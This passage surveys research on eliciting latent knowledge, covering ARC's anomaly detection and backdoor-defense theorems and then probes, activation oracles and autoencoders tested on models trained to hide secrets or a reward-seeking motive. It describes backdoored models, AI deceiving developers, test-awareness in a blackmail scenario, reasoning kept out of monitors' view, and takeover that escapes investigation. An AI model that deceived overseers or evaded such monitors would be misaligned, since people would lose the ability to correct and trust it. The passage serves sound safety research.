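Several of these attempts could produce a reporter that translates some facts and simulates a human for others. For cases like this, ARC proposes using imitative generalization to extract a translator from the dishonest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues add that people can extract something less than a finished translator, as long as they can work out from it how to translate. The plan also requires the search to find useful tricks at least as well as gradient descent does. They think human judgment might even give the search an advantage.

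How much people could extract depends on how much translation the training made worthwhile. Suppose that a mixture contains a simulator of 10⁹ gates and a partial translator of the same size that covers a tenth of human concepts. On the simple version of the repaired penalty, without stand-ins, the mixture scores 2 × 10⁹ plus the size of the non-human part of the predictor that it doesn't need. The full translator scores 10¹⁰. The mixture therefore scores lower if the facts it translates depend on more than 99.2% of the non-human part. Facts that the predictor computes late can meet this condition, since they can depend on almost everything computed earlier.

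People would then have a translator for only a tenth of their concepts. That might be enough if one of those concepts was whether the camera is working. Christiano and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a developer should train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering, because a simulator is unlikely to report tampering that a person wouldn't see. The method needs only one reporter to translate the relevant fact, as long as training doesn't reward any of them for raising false alarms.

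## Looking for abnormal reasoning instead of translating, and what it costs

From late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursued a weaker goal than translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a way to detect when a predictor produces a reassuring forecast for an unusual reason, without identifying that reason.

The method starts with videos in which the diamond looks safe and really is. In the predictor's forecasts for these videos, millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent across camera angles and from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor's weights must produce this pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame resembles the last. The developer finds this explanation with an automatic search, then checks whether it still accounts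 for the predictor's forecast for a new plan.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the normal explanation for it no longer applies because the diamond's atoms did not stay in place. The explanation also fails when someone tampers with the camera, because the camera no longer records light from the diamond. ARC argues that it would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave identical atoms in the same positions.

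To state this more generally, let f(x) be a number computed from the predictor's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let E[f] be its average over the training set. For a new input x*, the method divides the difference into two parts:

f(x*) − E[f] = part due to the mechanisms at work in training + part due to new mechanisms

Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs, this approach looks for abnormal reasoning in the predictor. A strange input passes if the predictor handles it in the usual way.

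Looking for abnormal reasoning saves the developer most of the work of translation. Nobody has to match the predictor's concepts to human ones or label a perfect deception, and the explanation can be far too long for a person to read. The method also doesn't train anything to reproduce human answers, so it can't select a human simulator through training. However, it reveals only that something is unusual. That would be enough to reject a plan, but the developer still has to spend the compute to find the explanation.

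### Which reasons count as normal

A real predictor will have many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond, and the training set may include tampering that nobody noticed. ARC therefore assumes only that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the safe-looking cases. Suppose ε is 0.5% and the predictor's reasons are as follows.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of safe-looking cases in training |
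|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The vault stops a thief | 9.9% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% |

The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but any set that covers at least 99.5% of the cases could be the full list of good ones. Only the set of all three reasons and the set of the first two qualify. A new forecast passes if every qualifying set explains it. The second set leaves out tampering, so the method flags a forecast that relies on it, while a forecast in which the vault stops a thief passes.

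The method can also raise false alarms when the diamond looks safe for a good but rare reason. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion and the diamond's apparent stability has a billion equally common causes, so the method cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, but worries more about a vault trained when there were no robberies. If the vault later uses a clever new defense, the reason the diamond looks safe will also be new, and the method may flag it just as it flags tampering.

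Such false alarms would not break any of ARC's three limits, because the predictor would forecast as well as before. But an owner who had to reject every inventive defense would get less from the predictor than a rival who ignored the warnings, and ARC adopted the limits so that owners would not be tempted to gain an advantage that way.

As a remedy, ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both readings depend on whether the diamond is there. They agree for the same reason after a clever defense, but if someone has tampered with both sensors, they agree because of the tampering. The method could therefore examine why the sensors agree instead of why the diamond looks safe. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

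### What finding an explanation should cost

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) treats finding explanations as the step most likely to fail. Its case for optimism starts from a search that tries every possible model of b bits until one forecasts well, which takes at most 2ᵇ attempts. If b bits are also enough to explain the model's behavior, a similar search will find the explanation in at most 2ᵇ attempts. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the hope would be that 175 billion parameters are enough to explain why "happy" and "smile" tend to appear together.

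The argument has to hold for each step of training, because developers don't train models by exhaustive search. Whenever training makes a small change to the model, a change no larger than that would have to be enough to update the explanation. If this works for a search that tries random small changes, ARC finds it very plausible that it also works for gradient descent. The developer could then learn the explanation alongside the model.

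Even if the argument succeeds, it allows more computation than ARC's limit does. If finding the explanation takes as much computation as finding the model, the total computation for training doubles. In an exhaustive search, each bit saved halves the work, so finding an explanation seven bits shorter than the model would add less than 1%. With gradient descent, such a small difference in length would probably save much less.

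Explanations can also be longer than the models they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to specify, but a regularity in what observers see might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. Trying every such pattern could take 2⁵⁰ times as long as trying every set of rules. ARC responds that a pattern creates a noticeable regularity only if it appears repeatedly while the model simulates random cells. A search that spends as much computation on random cells as the model does should therefore find it too. For example, a glider fits in a block of nine cells, and a random grid matches any particular arrangement of nine cells at about one position in 512.

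ARC combines these arguments into a conjecture:

cost of finding an explanation ≤ cost of finding the model + cost of running it

In 2022, ARC had no proof and no clear counterexample. It considered the objection that its plan merely moved the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations". ARC replied that a formal definition of an explanation would at least replace a philosophical problem with a well-defined search. That would be progress, but it wouldn't settle whether the search is computationally feasible.

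ARC connects the conjecture to a more basic one, that some efficient procedure can distinguish plans that keep people safe from plans that tamper with the sensors. If no such procedure exists, training could not find an honest reporter that was fast enough, even with perfect labels for every possible situation. Penalties would not help either, since they only influence which reporter training selects from those it can find.

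### Primes and impostors

Christiano's best candidate for two mechanisms that are hard to tell apart comes from testing whether a number is prime. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. One tests n by picking a random a and checking whether the remainders match. The examples with 91 and 341 come from MIT lecture notes.

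| n | a | Remainder of aⁿ | Result | Is n prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2 | Pass | Yes |
| 91 | 2 | 37 | Fail | No, 7 × 13 |
| 341 | 2 | 2 | Pass | No, 11 × 31 |
| 341 | 3 | 168 | Fail | No, 11 × 31 |
| 561 | Any | Same as a | Pass | No, 3 × 11 × 17 |

A second value of a exposes 341, but no value exposes 561. If a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that does not divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave a remainder of 0. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by 3, 11 and 17, they also do when divided by 561.

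A prime such as 563 passes for a simpler reason. Its only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1.

Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers. There are only 43 below one million, compared with 78,498 primes, but a search can still find them. Suppose an AI has learned only this test, and someone asks it for a prime that is a multiple of 11 and greater than 11. No such prime exists, so any number it finds that passes for every a will be a Carmichael number. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to the diamond appearing on camera, being prime corresponds to the diamond being safe, and being a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering.

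One reader objected that this was simply a gap in the AI's abilities, since an AI that has never encountered a form of tampering cannot use it deliberately. Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to understand what it has found. It can correctly predict that a number will pass, and keep trying numbers until one does.

Primality is not a genuine counterexample, because mathematicians have fast tests that do separate the two cases. One of them, the Miller–Rabin test, can expose 561 using a = 2:

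1. 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime.
2. Halve the exponent. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1.
3. Halve it again. 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67.
4. So 67² must leave a remainder of 1, and it does, because 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1.
5. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could have squares that leave a remainder of 1. Therefore 561 is not prime.

The better test adds almost no running time, because a computer can obtain these remainders while calculating 2⁵⁶⁰. But it is difficult to find. People knew Fermat's test for centuries before they discovered tests like this one in the 1970s, and nobody has an automatic way to turn Fermat's test into the better one. To fit ARC's argument about computational cost, the improvement would have to add fewer parameters than the original test uses. It might, for instance, specify which parts of the original to randomize.

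Christiano knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly distinct but no known efficient procedure could tell them apart. He considered this weak evidence that no such case exists, because that claim covers every possible circuit. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

If the claim is false, the conjectured bound on the computation needed for translation could still hold, because the predictor arguably doesn't "know" about the tampering. Christiano warns against being reassured by this, because an AI that could not tell safety from tampering might still choose actions that disempower people. Developers would then need to rely on some special feature of tampering, for example by protecting the sensors so well that fooling them would be harder than guarding the diamond.

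### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove some limits on how much computation it takes to detect a hidden mechanism. They study backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave on a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
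2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* that gives the opposite answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with 50% probability, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function as well as run it. The attacker cannot choose the trigger, because if it could, the original and altered functions would be interchangeable and defense would be impossible.

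For a defender with unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension, d, of the set of functions the attacker can use. This is the size of the largest group of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer on a single number, but none can answer 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

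max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore be almost certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The winning strategy is to learn what the function normally does and check whether the suspicious answer fits. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender takes samples of about 200,000 inputs, each with at most a 20% chance of including an input that the attacker altered. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. By the proof's estimate, a defender who uses enough samples wins about 98.5% of the time, but making the predictions takes exponential time.

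An efficient defender must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that such a defender exists for any set of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. ARC's limit on computation is much stricter. In the proof, the defender learns more than 900 separate copies of the function to reach 99% confidence. A better proof might need fewer, but retraining a large model even twice would exceed ARC's limit.

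Defense can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that is k checks deep. Suppose each tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻³⁰. The attacker's change can affect so few inputs only if f and f* together make at least 30 checks on the trigger, so at least one of them makes 15 or more. But a random input has at most a 3% chance of reaching a leaf that deep in f. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the tree makes 15 or more checks, and will be right at least 97% of the time.

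This defense takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, so it would easily meet ARC's limit. It examines how the function reached its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to. Few other examples are known, however, and simple checks can fail on slightly richer functions. Thomas Read, who worked with ARC on the paper, found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input even though no individual part of the formula ever receives an unusual combination of values.

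Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for general circuits, given two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique, which could also hide a human simulator inside a reporter, rewrites a circuit so that no efficient observer can tell it apart from the rewritten version of any other circuit of similar size with the same behavior.

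The attacker begins with a function whose answers look random but come from a secret key. The altered function contains a damaged copy of the key that gives the correct answer everywhere except on the trigger, where the function is programmed to give the wrong answer. After obfuscation, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win the same game, so the defense fails only because the defender's computation is limited.

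Under ARC's worst-case standard, this rules out any method that needs to detect every possible backdoor from only the finished model and the suspicious input. Raising the compute limit from 1% to a hundredfold would not help. However, the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such models, and the paper describes this construction as unlikely to arise that way. The defender would win easily with the undamaged key, and a developer who watched all of training might have equally useful information. ARC now plans to rely on such information and, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights.

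The encouraging theorems are also limited because the trigger in the game is random, whereas an AI that deceives its developers would learn for itself when to misbehave. Relearning the model from examples might then reproduce the deception.

### Coincidences that need an explanation

Searching for explanations is pointless if some behavior has none. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle" that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025) turns the principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

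The circuits are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, and they act on strings of 3n bits. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of their outputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending the same way, so

probability of P ≈ (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

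For n = 20, the expected number of such outputs is about a million, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones.

The conjecture is that a single polynomial-time checking procedure can recognize all such reasons. The procedure receives a circuit and advice of length at most polynomial in the circuit's size. For every circuit with property P, some advice must make the procedure accept, and for 99% of random circuits, the procedure must reject whatever advice it receives.

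If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Neyman acknowledges that many theorists also doubt the 99% version. He reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with property P had a very obvious structure that accounted for it. This is mild support for the conjecture, since structure could be much harder to find in larger circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with one additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Disproving a stronger version would therefore refute either the original conjecture or the assumption.

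The principle does not require a reason for every unlikely event. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the backdoor theorems, points out that 10 bits can specify about 1,000 possible coincidences, so if each has a 1% chance, about 10 should happen for no reason. The coincidence in the conjecture is far less likely. With n = 20, one can specify a random circuit of the kind Neyman describes in about 230,000 bits, while the odds against P are about 2^1,500,000 to 1, so chance alone should not produce a circuit with property P even among all the circuits of that size.

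The conjecture limits the length of an explanation and the time needed to check it, and ARC expects the length to grow almost in proportion to the circuit's size. But it doesn't limit the time needed to find the explanation, and even a short proof can take an impossibly long time to find. So the conjecture could be true without settling how much computation honest reporting needs, because the separate conjecture about the computation needed to find explanations would still be open. If it were false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

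### Competing with random sampling

During 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, in which researchers run a model on random inputs and count how often something happens. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing the model beforehand might never reveal the problem. On small language models with one to four layers, methods that looked inside the model estimated the probability of rare outputs better than sampling did.

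Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how much computation this could save. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a developer would need about 10¹⁸ random trials to see it once. A developer who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability from a few million samples and multiply the results.

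For events this rare, a method that was only as efficient as sampling would be useless, because 10¹⁸ runs would far exceed any compute budget. The savings come from knowing the structure, here that the conditions are independent, and discovering that structure also takes computation.

ARC has made the most progress with networks that have little structure to discover. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights by calculating how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. On average over such networks, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. ARC has since organized a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks. But networks get their useful structure from training, and according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not fully understand a single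 nontrivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In comments on *Returning to ARC*, he writes that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of these networks has only 432 parameters. He also says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. ARC therefore still limits how much computation a method can use, even though it is no longer training reporters.

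In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who thinks its full plan has almost no chance of working, doubts that an explanation small enough to be practical would cover the right things. Matolcsi accepts that training gives a model a useful picture of the world, because the model's limited capacity goes to whatever improves its performance. But a model's plans to deceive its developers may contribute nothing to its performance during training, so a search for the most useful explanation could leave them out. A search that included everything irrelevant to performance would use up its capacity on countless harmless details. Matolcsi does not see how a search could reliably pick out the deception and leave out the rest.

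This is a serious objection to the argument that an explanation need not be longer than the model, because an explanation within that length might still omit the one mechanism that matters. ARC did not try to hide the criticism. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended Matolcsi's essays to readers who want to understand the objections. However, one vocal critic, who had spent about three months at ARC, wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* and later described it as a nuanced admission of having been wrong.

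In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) divides ARC's approach into two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining something a model does is not much harder than finding a model that does it. This is essentially the cost conjecture of 2022, and he gives it less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, where people who found surprising patterns by hand have usually managed to explain them by hand too.

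Winning both bets would still leave part of the original problem unsolved. Christiano suggests using an estimator to calculate the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply if an AI starts to seize control, even though the estimator has no concept of "seizing control". But he acknowledges that this fails if the AI succeeds so completely that no investigation would reveal it. The SmartVault's perfect screen is a small example. To handle such cases, developers would have to consider what causes the observations as well as the observations themselves, which was the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection. By June 2026, ARC had mostly put that idea on hold, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Without one, nobody can calculate how much computation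 it would need.

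## What reading knowledge out of present models costs

Researchers already have several other ways to read knowledge out of existing language models, and the compute each one needs is easy to work out. The least demanding needs so much less than ARC's limit that ARC's worst case may seem the wrong thing to plan for.

### What each kind of reader costs

A language model is a predictor of text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A reporter for a language model gets its answers from these activations.

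The simplest reporter is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. For an activation of 10,000 numbers, this takes about 2 × 10⁴ operations. A model with 10¹¹ parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The probe therefore adds about one ten-millionth to the model's computation per token.

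A probe can be used to answer only one question. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more general tool, the J++ lens, which shows the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It needs only one linear map per layer. For a layer 10,000 numbers wide, applying the map takes about 2 × 10⁸ operations, and scoring 100,000 possible words would take another 2 × 10⁹. Together that is about 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

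An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues make each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model being studied, so the two are the same size. If the oracle reads one activation for every token of the original text, as in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), it roughly doubles the computation. Further questions about the same text can take much less, because the developer can store and reuse the oracle's processing of the activations. With 1,000 tokens of text and 50 tokens for each question and answer, the first question adds 105% to the computation needed to run the original model on the text, and each later one adds 5%.

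The most expensive reader is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible:

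loss = average squared distance between the original and the reconstructed activation

The method needs no labels, and nobody has to think of the right question in advance. But the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every activation would take about 500 times as much compute as running the model.

Averaging neighboring activations and describing only the average saves computation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, average up to 256 activations at a time and limit each description to 150 tokens. The table shows approximately how much computation each option takes for the model with 10¹¹ parameters, excluding the short fixed prompt that a verbalizer also reads.

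| Reader | Extra operations per token of text | Extra running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 × 10⁴ | 0.00001% |
| J++ lens on one layer | 2 × 10⁹ | 1% |
| Activation oracle, one question | 2 × 10¹¹ | 100% |
| Autoencoder, every activation | 10¹⁴ | 50,000% |
| Autoencoder, averages of 256 activations | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 59% |
| Autoencoder, one activation in 50,000 | 2 × 10⁹ | 1% |

Averaging across positions can hide what the developer is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mostly at one position. But it made signs that a model was inventing information easier to find, as long as the average did not extend beyond the invented passage.

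Training these tools is a smaller problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about 65 million tokens, which took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on one H200 for a model with 70 billion. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens uses about 150,000 times as many. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the main stage of training an autoencoder in a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this stage took at most about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so this stage added at most about 0.1% to that total.

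None of these methods changes the model, so its forecasts don't get worse. Probes and lenses already fit within ARC's three budgets. Training oracles and autoencoders also takes an acceptable amount of compute, but running them on everything takes too much. A developer can still use them selectively, like the vault owner who asks about only the winning plan.

### Alice and Bob

A method that takes little compute is of little use unless it recovers what the model knows. To test this, researchers need a model that knows one thing and says another. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 such models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, models given "Bob" were trained to accept a sum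 only if its first digit was one too high, so 31 + 48 = 89 counted as true and 31 + 48 = 79 as false.

The researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This imitates the situation ARC cares about, in which people can label only easy cases and the model's own answers are wrong. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that had learned Bob's answers got 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts got 0.87. The best probe closed 75% of the gap between them, which puts it at about 0.79. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it closed 89%.

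So the correct answer was still present in the model's activations when the model gave the wrong one, and a probe could find it using almost no compute. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but on later layers it was harder to predict whether they would follow the truth or the model's output.

Probes trained without labels did worse. One kind is trained to find a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. Trained on all of Alice's and Bob's questions, it closed only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. This fits ARC's suspicion that consistency alone is not enough to identify the truth.

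### Secrets

Later experiments used models that conceal what they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which it hints at a secret word but never says it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added other secrets, such as the user's gender, which the model uses in its replies but denies knowing.

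Karvonen and colleagues had not trained their oracle on activations from models with secrets. They gave it activations from such models and asked it directly for the secret. It gave the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On another task, where the model follows a coded instruction and hides it, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

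The best technique Cywiński and colleagues found was to write the beginning of a confession, such as "The secret is", and let the model continue. This takes a few more tokens and requires neither a reporter nor looking inside the model. But it is hard to rely on because it works only if the model completes the sentence truthfully.

The oracles also failed to recover most of the facts the models had learned. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favorite foods, then gave the oracles the models' activations from a prompt that contained only a name. On the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly. The models got over 80% right when the questions were open-ended, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

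Autoencoders have had some success in a more realistic test. Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the system scoring its answers would rate highly, and to hide this motive. An AI investigator then had to work out why the model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an investigator with an autoencoder found the motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, while one with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

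Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but cannot state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so these questions would not reveal much hidden knowledge in it.

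### Can anyone trust the descriptions?

Autoencoders often produce descriptions that contain fabricated claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions tend to get the general theme of a text right but get details wrong, such as which Korean king it mentions. The researchers therefore give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens. Although claims about the text are easy to check, nobody can directly check claims about what the model believes.

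The researchers could check whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. When they made tests of Claude Opus 4.6 look more realistic, the descriptions generally suggested less often that the model suspected a test. But the method missed suspicions that the model had written down. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the researchers read 50 activations from each long response and found suspicion less often than the model expressed it openly. At 500 tokens each, 50 descriptions take 25,000 tokens, several times the length of the response.

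The training goal is partly responsible for false claims in the descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that reconstruction requires a description to contain enough information but does not penalize false additions. If "the user is a doctor" and "the user is a lawyer" lead to the same reconstructed activation, training does not favor the true one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the consequences in 40 conversations. The true description of an activation won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, eight per conversation. It won only 56–64% of the time, not much better than chance, when compared with fluent descriptions of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims. A description can therefore clearly belong to the right activation and still be wrong about the fact that matters.

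More training does not reliably reduce false claims in the descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) finds that with more training, descriptions become more useful for predicting behavior but also include more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own models, so the increase may depend on the model or the measurement method. Chen proposes training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which keeps the gains and slows the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model check the claims during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

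Oracles have a similar weakness. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guess wrongly and rarely express doubt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic that people will catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because more of its thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

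### The case for aiming at real models

Language models learn from human writing, and in the experiments above a probe could read much of what they know with a ten-millionth of the compute needed to run them. These results support a view quite different from that of ARC, which worries that a predictor might think in concepts so foreign that translating them takes a lot of compute. If this pattern continues, honest reporting already takes little compute. The remaining problem would be reliability, which researchers can work on by experiment.

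In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, larger models have not become as hard to interpret as many researchers feared, and reading some facts may require looking at only one neuron.

A probe that reads a model's knowledge can also be useful if it is sometimes wrong. Mallen and colleagues point out that it only needs to make different mistakes from those in the model's answers and those the human supervisors make. If a supervisor misses 10% of thefts, a probe misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, only 2% of thefts will get past both. This improvement doesn't count toward meeting ARC's worst-case standard.

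Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. People who work this way can argue that ARC spent years on predictors nobody has built, while imperfect tools that need little compute were finding real faults. For example, the output of one autoencoder suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was answering English prompts in Russian because it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then traced the fault to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

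That last case is hard to explain if the autoencoder was only simulating a human reader. The descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt pointed to it, so a person reading the same words would have had no reason to think of it.

### ARC's reply

ARC's answer follows because the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training. Researchers can score a reader only on questions whose answers they know, so a high score doesn't show which of the two they have trained.

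Mallen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could be detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in training. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts distinguishes these two possibilities but doesn't rule out a third.

| What the probe has learned to read | Alice's prompts | Bob's prompts | A theft behind a perfect screen |
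|---|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | Right | Right | "It is gone" |
| What the model will say | Right | Wrong | Whatever the model says |
| What a well-informed person would believe | Right | Right | "It is there" |

The experiment is good evidence against the explanation in the middle row, at least for probes on the middle layers. It doesn't help distinguish between the other two. By Bayes' rule, if both explanations predict success equally well, repeated successes don't change the odds between them.

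A probe with 10,000 weights can't contain a model of human reasoning, but it may be able to reuse the language model's. A language model has to predict what people write, so it may already work out what a person would believe and store the result where a probe can read it. A probe that reads this belief and a probe that reads the fact have the same number of weights, and each takes 2 × 10⁴ operations, so a penalty on length or time would not favor either one.

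*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles can take a similar shortcut by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text, which can look just as good in a test as reading the model's knowledge. An oracle can't get the Taboo word this way, because the word isn't in the text. But it might still read the activation for some questions and guess from the text for others.

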